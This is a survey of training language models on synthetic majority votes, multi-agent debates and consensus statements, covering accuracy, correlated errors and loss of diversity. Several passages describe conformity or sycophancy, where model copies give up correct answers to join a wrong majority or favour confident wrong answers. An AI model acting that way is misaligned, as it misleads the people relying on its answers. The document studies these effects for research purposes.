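# Training language models on synthetic consensus and debate texts: effects on alignment and diversity

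## What consensus and debate texts are and how models are trained on them

Synthetic data is training text written or labelled by a language model instead of a person. Some of it comes from several copies of a model that answer the same question, then vote, argue, or draft a statement they could all accept. A developer then trains a model on the resulting text. Often this is the same model that produced the text, so the developer can repeat the process with the new version.

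### Four kinds of training material

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) prints three replies from people in Britain to the question of whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted limits such as 30 mph in built-up areas to be reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because slower driving would cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third was mostly content with the current limits. Suppose three copies of one language model had given these replies.

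A developer could reduce each reply to yes or no and keep the more common answer. Training then treats this answer, called a majority label or consensus answer, as correct because most copies gave it. The label can hide conditions that were in the replies. In the speed-limit case, the reply about built-up areas means "no" for fast roads and "yes" for town streets, so the developer's reading of it decides which answer wins two to one.

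The copies could also read each other's replies and revise their own over one or more rounds, which is called multi-agent debate. The developer can then keep the whole transcript, including positions that a copy took and later dropped.

A consensus statement is a text that people or models who disagree can all endorse. Bakker and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write them. The model drafted sixteen candidates, a second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, and the draft with the highest average predicted agreement was chosen. In an example about speed limits, the chosen statement was that the current limits are appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near places such as schools and more education about fuel and pollution. Two of the three participants had wanted some limit lowered, but the statement left this out. Other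 systems choose the statement differently. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives of the users write candidate statements and rank them all, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Finally, a judge can read the exchange and decide who argued better, and the model is trained on that verdict, usually a number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

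Tillmann (2025) notes in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that papers do not always make clear whether "consensus" means that nobody objects to the proposed answer or that a majority supports it, and reserves the word for the first meaning. A majority label can be called a consensus answer even when a third of the copies disagree with it, while a consensus statement is meant to have no objections.

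### Checkable and contested questions

Arithmetic problems, unlike questions about speed limits, have known correct answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li et al., 2023) gives an example about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model set up the algebra badly, tried some values and arrived at 225 gems. Another counted 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for the correct total of 595 gems. After reading that solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

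Anyone can check the total number of gems by adding them up, so a researcher can measure how often the majority is right, and how often a model trained on majority labels is right afterwards. On a contested question, a majority label shows only how common a view was among the copies. Bakker and colleagues make a similar distinction between summarizing an article, which can be checked against the facts in the article, and deciding whether to tax sugary drinks, on which reasonable and well-informed people can disagree.

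The line between checkable and contested questions is not always clear. The claim that slower driving saves fuel is checkable even though the policy is contested. Other questions have a right answer that nobody can easily verify, such as whether a summary of a very long document is accurate. Kenton and colleagues designed their method for tasks without an answer key, but they trained on mathematics because they needed a key to measure whether the method worked. They used the correct answers in evaluation and kept them out of the debate training. Most of the evidence about training on debate also comes from questions with known answers, and how far it applies to contested questions is a separate issue.

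### Where the idea came from

Debate entered AI research as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange helps a judge who had not thought about passports to decide. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the three researchers thought should be tested in each setting. Their one experiment used images of digits and a judge model that saw only a few pixels. When two debating agents chose which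 six pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Training was the purpose from the start. The debate exists to shape the agents, and a trained agent can simply answer.

Du and colleagues used the word "debate" for a more cooperative process, with no judge and no winner. They show each copy of a model the other copies' answers and prompt it for an updated response. The difference matters when training on the transcripts, because Du's copies reach a group answer by switching positions, while an agent that switches its argument in the 2018 game concedes and loses. Du and colleagues did no training, but they pointed out that the output could become training data, creating a loop of self-improvement. Several of the same researchers built that loop in *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025). Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) then compared several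 training methods on the same debates in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, while Kenton and colleagues returned to the adversarial game and its judge.

### What training does with the losing answers

Suppose three copies of a model vote on the treasure chest problem, and two solutions give 595 while one gives 225. The training methods differ mainly in how they handle the solution that gives 225.

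Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen text. The developer keeps the two solutions that reached 595 and adjusts the model to minimise

$$-\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^{+}$ is a kept solution and $\pi(y^{+} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to it. The losing solution goes in the bin. Its probability falls only because the winners' probability rises. Subramaniam and colleagues made a partial exception for models that act as critics. They trained these on a copy's whole run of answers, from first to last, and deliberately included runs that started with an answer the final vote rejected. The losing answer then stays in the training text, as a mistake on the way to something better.

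Preference optimisation uses the losing answer directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. Each update makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The vote supplies the preferences in debate data, a role mostly filled by people in the original experiments. If two copies answer 595 and one answers 225, the vote gives two pairs, each with a 595 solution preferred to the 225 solution. A unanimous vote gives no pairs, so DPO cannot use it. KTO, a related method, uses single solutions labelled good or bad, with weights to offset an imbalance between the labels, which helps when most copies agree. Both methods act on the full text of a solution, so sound steps in a losing solution can become less likely along with the bad ones.

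Reinforcement learning has the model write fresh answers and scores them. The usual version in this field is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

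Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, $A_i$, is positive and less likely if it is negative, while an advantage of zero has no effect. If the reward is 1 for matching the majority label and 0 otherwise, and six of eight answers match, each matching answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each dissenting answer about −1.73. If only one of the eight dissented, its advantage would be −2.65. Training therefore pushes harder against dissenting answers when they are rarer, even if they are correct. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model does not change.

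Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety where the model might otherwise settle on a single high-reward answer. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible trained model has a known form:

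$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

For example, a model might output 595 in 60% of its attempts before training. If that answer earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, the formula implies that the trained model will output 595 in about 92% of attempts at $\beta = 0.5$ and in more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

The penalty also discourages strange new text more strongly than it discourages the loss of a minority view. Lambert writes that its common form becomes large when the new model assigns high probability to text that was unlikely under the reference model. It increases far less when the new model stops producing something the reference model used to produce. In the example, moving entirely to 595 results in a penalty of about 0.5 units of KL, while moving entirely to an answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand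 attempts results in about 6.9.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) left out the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, on the grounds that it can restrict exploration. They gave two copies of a model opposing personas and a dilemma, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, and trained with GRPO on the dialogue. A separate model judged whether the two had agreed on a concrete plan. Dialogues without agreement after seven turns received no reward, so the losing text is a dialogue that fails to reach agreement, whatever the merits of either side.

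### Three kinds of diversity

Claims that training "reduces diversity" can refer to different losses. One is a loss of variety in the reasoning that leads to a single answer. Du and colleagues mention finding the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. One person sees the right angle and multiplies, another works out an angle with the law of cosines, and both should get the same result. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) warns that common metrics mix up this kind of variety with rewording, so a model that repeats one method in new words can score as diverse.

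Another kind of diversity is the range of opinions that one model expresses. *More Is Not More* (2026) measures it by removing facts, procedural advice and hedging, converting each remaining opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distance between all pairs. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts answers as diverse only if they contain substantively different valid knowledge, regardless of phrasing.

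Diversity can also be measured between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended query from each of 25 models. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight models. If each model's answers were distinct from those of the others, all 50 would have come from one model. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of this similarity is expected because the answers respond to the same prompt, although some remains after they correct for that.

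These kinds of diversity can change independently. A model could settle on one way to solve equations and still voice many political views. Two models could also each voice many views without differing from each other.

### The hope and the fears

Consensus and debate texts are attractive because they can provide a better training signal than any single answer the model would give. Samanta and colleagues describe finding such a signal as the core difficulty of self-improvement. Du and colleagues report cases in which every copy of the model began with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.

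But this training also raises three fears. The first is collapse, in which training a model on its own output narrows what it can produce. Subramaniam and colleagues saw a small version of this when they repeatedly fine-tuned a single model on its debate results. Its accuracy levelled off after one round and then fell as its answers shrank to a small range.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with someone because of their view rather than any evidence or argument, is a known side effect of training on human preferences. Between models it is usually called conformity. Du and colleagues found their model copies "agreeable" and suspected that earlier training was the cause. Selection by vote could reinforce the habit. When the vote decides which first answers were mistakes, a copy that gives up a correct answer to join a wrong majority appears to have corrected itself.

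The remaining concern is that all the models' opinions may converge if later models learn from labels, statements and verdicts supplied by similar models. Contested questions have no agreed answers that would reveal this loss of diversity.

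## When several models together are more accurate than one

A developer who trains a model on majority labels assumes that the majority is right more often than a single copy of the model. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, gives conditions under which this is true for human voters. The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance $p$, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy increases as the group grows and approaches 100%.

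With five voters, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five voters are right. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such voters, this rises to 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five voters is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15%.

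Models often choose among many possible answers, which makes the condition easier to meet. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of the theorem in which the right answer only has to be more likely than any other single answer. A model that solves an arithmetic problem 40% of the time can still do well in a vote if its wrong answers are spread over dozens of numbers. On a yes-or-no question, all the errors go to the one wrong answer.

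### Errors that come together

Copies of a model share everything they learned in training, so their errors are not necessarily independent, even in a simple vote where no copy sees another's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the same warning about people. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all.

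Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on average, but 40% of the questions contain a trap. It is right nine times in ten on questions without a trap and four times in ten on questions with one. A majority vote of five copies is then right on about 72% of questions, compared with 84% if the model were right 70% of the time on every question. With 25 copies the figure drops to 66%, and with an unlimited number it would be 60%, because the majority would be wrong on every trap question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, as samples from one model accumulate, the accuracy of the vote converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is the right one.

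A standard formula measures how much of a group's size survives correlation. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ voters as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

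For independent voters the bracket equals 1. The correlated group's result therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent group, with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

members. However many voters join, this effective number never exceeds $1/r$. In the example with the traps, $r$ is about 0.29, so five copies count as 2.3 voters and no number of copies can count as more than 3.5.

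The effective number measures how steady a vote is, not how accurate it is. In the example, adding copies raises the effective number while accuracy falls from 72% towards 60%.

### Ten forecasters that count as one or two

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to groups of language models that bet on answers. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is right, and the share price is the group's estimate of the probability that it is. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each question offered one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The copies traded in random order over three rounds, saw the current price, and bought only when their stated confidence was above it. Each started with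 $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next, so a copy that was often right gained influence.

The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, but using ten copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of five to forty copies all scored between 66% and 70%.

To find out why, the researchers ran models from four families separately, with no market and no prices to copy. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent voters. The correlation was 0.40 between models from different families. Ten models, each from a different family, would count as about 2.2 voters, but this is a projection because the study had only four families.

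Begin and colleagues attribute the correlation between copies of a model to preference optimisation. They compared models before and after training with DPO. In Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. A pair of models from Princeton showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the Princeton model was right only 54% of the time before DPO, barely better than guessing between two options. Independent guesses do not correlate, so guessing may explain part of the low starting figure. Begin and colleagues suggest that DPO concentrates a model's probability on one preferred kind of answer, so its copies keep giving that kind of answer.

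Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affects the correlation. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed. They treat temperature as a contributor and DPO as the main cause.

The before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that DPO makes copies of one model more consistent with each other. The larger Tulu model also became more accurate, rising from 68% to 78%, which left less for a vote to add, so greater consistency is not necessarily a fault. None of these comparisons tests whether DPO leads *different* models to make the same mistakes, which is what most readers would take "monoculture" to mean. The correlation of 0.40 between model families could come from shared training data, similar preference training or the misconceptions TruthfulQA is built around.

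### Different models, similar mistakes

A larger survey confirms that switching to different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

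Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A developer who assembles a panel from the best available models is therefore choosing models that tend to make the same errors.

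Forecasts of real events show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from a forecasting site to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The measure itself produces part of the correlation, because forecasters who each say 50% make identical errors whatever happens. Human errors also overlap enough to reduce the benefit of averaging. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten people's forecasts helps only as much as averaging about 3.6 independent ones.

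Two studies measure how much accuracy a panel of models loses when its members tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the models by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining labels from unreliable annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

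*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help, but that depends on which model the vote is compared with. The vote scored higher than eleven of the fifteen models and almost ten points above the average of 0.746. To do better with a single model, a lawyer would have to know beforehand which was best. Still, fifteen independent voters with that average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, and the vote achieved less than half of that gain.

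At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, so fifteen models guessing independently at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore read too much into the figure when they take it to mean that the group "knows" the answer and the vote fails to recover it. A correct answer somewhere in the group is useful only if there is a better way than luck to pick it out.

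### What debate adds to a vote

Debate might supply that mark. In Du and colleagues' treasure chest problem, the copy of the model that made a mistake could read a correct solution and find its own error, which it couldn't do if the answers were only counted as votes. But a debate usually ends with a vote, so a fair test has to compare its result with a vote taken before the debate.

Choi and colleagues made this comparison with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences. The table gives some of their results for debates in which every copy reads every other copy's answer.

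| Model and task | One copy | Vote, no debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |

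With the Qwen model, debate did slightly better than voting on medicine and common sense but much worse on arithmetic, and longer debates lowered the average score. With three copies of GPT-4, a stronger model, voting and debate did almost equally well on four benchmarks.

The researchers explain the pattern with a mathematical model of belief. In the model, each copy has an urn of balls, with a different colour for each possible answer. The share of balls in the right answer's colour, $p$, is both the copy's belief in that answer and its chance of giving it. In each round, the copy reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

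Say the urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so $p$ is 0.7. Five identical copies answer, and the copy adds five balls. If all five answers are right, its belief rises to 12/15, or 0.8. If only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 0.6. On average 3.5 of the five are right, which gives 10.5/15, or 0.7 again. In general, with $S$ balls in the urn,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t}] = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{S+n} = p_{t-1}$$

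The first term in the numerator counts the balls already there, and the second is the number of right answers the copy can expect to read. Because the other copies are right exactly as often as this one, their answers leave its belief unchanged on average. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which go up and down but have the same expected value however many rounds are played.

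The urn also shows how debate could make the final vote slightly less accurate. All five copies read the same answers and add the same balls, so a round with unusually many wrong answers makes all of them more likely to be wrong. Because their errors are now correlated, the vote's accuracy falls from 83.7% before the debate to 82.6% after one round, even though each copy is on average as accurate as before.

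### Where the martingale argument fails

The equation assumes that the answers a copy reads come from copies whose average belief equals its own. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds if all the copies are identical and each reads every copy's answers, or if each reads only its own. It can fail when each copy reads only some of the others' answers. In a line of three, for example, the middle copy reads the answers from both ends, but the end copies do not read each other's, and after one round the copies' beliefs may differ. A copy's belief then drifts towards its neighbours' beliefs, which may be no closer to the truth.

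Mixing different models also breaks the condition, but if they all read each other's answers and their urns hold equal numbers of balls, the group's average belief stays the same. Weak models improve while strong ones get worse.

A more important assumption is that every answer adds exactly one ball. A clear proof and a lucky guess therefore have the same effect, so the urn model leaves out the quality of arguments, which is the reason to hold a debate. If copies can recognise a good argument, right answers add more balls than wrong ones, and belief in the right answer tends to rise. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each copy's private critique of what it reads, and shows that belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same upward drift by weighting answers by stated confidence, provided that confident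 answers are more often right. The proof also assumes that the identical copies have the same information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) instead gives forecasters different evidence, so each has something to tell the others.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much a bias towards the truth could improve accuracy. They used the answer key to freeze each copy's answer once it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 82.9%, six points above the vote without debate. Developers couldn't use this method on new questions, because it requires an answer key. The researchers also tested a practical substitute, in which each copy had a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer in each round. Its accuracy was 75.8%, higher than with ordinary debate but lower than with the vote alone.

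Their measurements only partly support the martingale. The average copy's accuracy barely changed over five rounds on most benchmarks, but this tracking starts after the first exchange of answers. On arithmetic, a Qwen copy working alone was right 81% of the time, while the average copy was right 54% of the time after the first exchange. On formal logic, the average copy's accuracy kept falling, from 49% to 40%. Reading other answers lowered accuracy in some of the experiments, which a belief that stays level on average cannot explain.

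The result also covers only questions with a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has no such list, so the proof does not rule out that debate improves its quality. Much text about contested questions is open-ended, but the proof gives no reason to expect that debate improves it.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, prove that no method of combining answers, including voting and debate, can yield more information about the right answer than the agents' private information put together. Copies of one model have nearly the same private information, so pooling it adds little. But models regularly fail to use information they have, and a copy that misses an error in its own algebra may spot it in another's. Debate can help in such cases. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues,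 2026) defines them exactly: some copy has proposed the right answer, the majority is wrong, and the group has evidence to tell the right proposal from the others.

### How a shared misconception wins a debate

In the urn model a wrong majority is bad luck that good luck elsewhere balances out. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe a process in which majorities feed on themselves. They suppose that a model first infers an underlying idea, $\theta$, from what it reads and then writes an answer that expresses this idea. If $x$ is the question and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the answers from the previous round, the weight that the model gives to an idea is proportional to

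$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The model would use only the first two factors if it worked alone. The product contains one factor for each answer the model has read, and Estornell and Liu call the product's effect "skew". Because these factors multiply, repeating an answer strongly increases its influence.

Suppose that a model working alone favours the right idea over a misconception by four to one, and that any answer expressing one of these ideas is three times as likely under that idea as under the other. One mistaken answer reduces the odds to four to three. Two reduce them to four to nine, and after five the misconception leads by 243 to four. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by three, so the result depends on the difference between the numbers of correct and mistaken answers. The model still slightly favours the right idea after three mistaken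 answers and two correct ones, but after four mistaken answers and one correct one it favours the misconception by about seven to one.

The model in this account follows Condorcet's independence assumption and treats five answers as five separate pieces of evidence, but five copies of a model may have learned the same misconception from the same training data. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, they eventually influence the model's response more than the question does. They also prove that the expected accuracy of a debate falls with each additional model that shares a misconception. They argue that adding more models is unlikely to help, because the added models probably learned the same thing.

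They tested part of this by showing a model eleven responses, a chosen number of which gave one randomly selected answer while the rest gave another. The more often the selected answer appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it, whether or not it was true. Showing the model only the five most dissimilar responses weakened the effect. Begin and colleagues found something similar when they told some debaters to argue for falsehoods. Debates between nine honest copies of a model and one arguing for falsehoods ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 44% when one copy was honest and nine argued for falsehoods. These experiments do not show whether models treat repeated answers as evidence or merely conform.

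Estornell and Liu also report that debate usually beat a single model. With six copies of GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 80% to 84% on yes-or-no questions and from 53% to 88% on arithmetic. But their main comparison doesn't include a simple vote, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from discussion. If copies tend to move towards the majority, most of them will improve whenever the majority is right, and the group's final result will be close to that of a vote taken before the debate.

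### What a consensus label carries into training

Training on majority labels can improve a model. If a model gives the right answer more often than any other, but not every time, a majority vote over several attempts is more reliable than a single attempt. A model trained on the winning answers can learn to give in one attempt what used to take a vote over five. The vote can only select an answer that at least one of the copies already produced. When the most common answer is wrong, the label passes on the error and discards any correct answers from the minority.

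Agreement is a weaker sign of truth than the number of votes suggests. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of these. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been unlikely to agree on a wrong answer for even one item. A developer who kept only the unanimous labels would have cleaner data, but about one in eleven labels would still be wrong, and the votes would not show which. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that when panels of models decide which preference labels to keep for training, and the judges' errors are positively correlated, adding judges adds independent evidence only up to a limit.

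Developers can estimate the damage from shared errors if they have some questions with known answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to decide how many votes to require when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are not equally harmful. Without known answers, shared errors are hard to detect and can be mistaken for correct answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for weaker models, whose answers were marked correct whenever they matched the grading model's mistakes. The grades were too low for stronger models, which were right on questions the grading model got wrong. A training reward based on such grades would favour the shared mistakes.

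A label also leaves out the reasons behind it. For the treasure chest problem, the label is only the number 595, without the steps of the correct solution that a model can check. A debate transcript can preserve the evidence that Zhao and colleagues consider necessary for debate to beat a vote, along with any bad arguments that persuaded the other copies.

The jury theorem does not apply to contested questions, because it requires an answer that is correct independently of the vote. Even where people have supplied an answer, agreement between copies of a model may reveal little about it. One of Choi and colleagues' benchmarks tests whether a model can predict which of two replies a human annotator preferred. A single copy of Qwen matched the annotator 47.7% of the time, a vote of five copies 48.7%, and a vote after two rounds of debate 49.7%. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. If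 ten copies of a model agree that the speed limit should stay as it is, a developer learns little more than from asking one or two.

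## Training on the majority answer of a debate

Samanta and colleagues print a debate in which the majority answer is wrong. Three copies of a small model are asked how far a car can go on a full 12-gallon tank if it has gone 100 miles since its last fill-up and takes 4 gallons to fill again. One copy divides 100 by 4, multiplies by 12 and gets the right answer, 300 miles. Another also finds 25 miles per gallon, but gets the next step wrong and answers 48. The third makes a mistake in the middle of the calculation and also answers 48. After the copies have read each other's solutions, 48 still wins the vote, so a developer who trains on this debate will reward the mistake and reject the correct solution.

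In a sample of 742 questions, Samanta and colleagues found that 68.0% of the majority's solutions were correct, compared with 28.1% of the minority's. About a third of the text that training would favour was therefore wrong, and more than a quarter of the text it would reject was right. Sorting the same solutions by the model's own confidence separated correct from incorrect ones less well, as 51.5% of the confident solutions and 33.2% of the unconfident ones were correct.

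The majority answer is a noisy training signal, but three groups of researchers have trained models on it without ground-truth labels, and most of the models became more accurate. The groups disagree about which training method works best, and part of the improvement has little to do with debate.

### Separate models for answering and criticising

Subramaniam and colleagues start with six copies of one model and a training set of 500 questions with no answer key. Three copies, the generators, write the opening answers. The other three, the critics, read summaries of the other copies' answers and write new ones. The majority final answer becomes the label. The researchers then train each generator only on its own opening answers that match the label. They train each critic on full sequences of answers that end at the label, including some that began with a different answer. The trained models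 then debate again to produce data for another round of training.

If all the copies trained on one pool of winning solutions, they would come to write similar solutions, and a debate between them would have little to work with. Subramaniam and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how separate training data can push copies apart instead. A copy has skills $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ in three topics, which add up to 1. It trains on the questions it gets right, so its best topic supplies the most training data:

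$$S_A \leftarrow S_A\left(1+\frac{S_A}{S_A+S_B+S_C}\right)$$

The other two skills follow the same rule, and all three are then rescaled to sum to 1 because the copy's capacity is limited. A copy that starts by chance at 0.36 in topic A and 0.32 in each of the others reaches about 0.42 in topic A and 0.29 in the others after five rounds. Another copy might start with a small lead in topic B and drift toward that topic. This is only a sketch of what may have happened, because the real experiments measured differences between the copies' texts, not between their topics.

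The table gives accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, after one round of training. The researchers used the three easiest of its five difficulty levels.

| Model | Untrained, alone | Untrained, in debate | One trained model, alone | Trained generators and critics, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 48.9% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 (4B) | 45.6% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
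| Mistral (7B) | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 46.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

The full method does best with every model, but it requires a debate for every question. Training one model on the debates and letting it answer alone added between 0.6 and 4.6 points. Debate without training added more for all four models. On this test, training made debates better, but a single model answering alone got much less of the benefit.

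This also affects a comparison that Subramaniam and colleagues emphasise. Their six debating models beat a single model trained with STaR, an older technique that trains a model on its own correct solutions, identified with an answer key. When one model trained on debate votes also answers alone, STaR does better on MATH for all three models they tried it on, scoring 53.0% with GPT-3.5, 51.8% with Phi-3 and 17.8% with Mistral. STaR had the advantage of several rounds of training and the true answers.

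The separate models kept improving with further rounds of training. Over five rounds, Phi-3 rose from 45.6% to 66.0%, with 58.8% after the first round, and Mistral rose from 16.6% to 28.2%, with 22.5% after the first. The single model declined after its first round, and sampling its answers at a higher temperature did not bring it up to the level of the separate models. Giving one LLaMA-3 model a different identity and role in each prompt, instead of training separate models, also fell short of that level. It scored 50.8%, about the same as an ordinary debate.

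The gains also carried over to other material. Mistral models trained on MATH did better on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than models trained on GSM8K itself with the comparison methods. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, LLaMA-3's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 68.8% after training on MMLU questions, while a debate among models without this training reached 65.8%.

### Putting the debate into one model

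A debate among six models requires running all six for every question. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model to answer alone with the benefit of debate.

They first changed the debate prompt, because the original from Du and colleagues gave minimal gains with small models. Copies dropped correct answers for confident wrong ones and tended to favor the longer explanation. In the replacement, called reflect-critique-refine, each copy says why its own answer might be wrong, points out a flaw in two other solutions, and may then change its answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning. The prompts in the appendix are looser. They ask a copy to look for errors in all the solutions and then defend its answer, correct it, or explain why it agrees with another copy. The new prompt raised the accuracy of three-copy debates over the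 original by 1.9 points on GSM8K and by 3.7 points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant.

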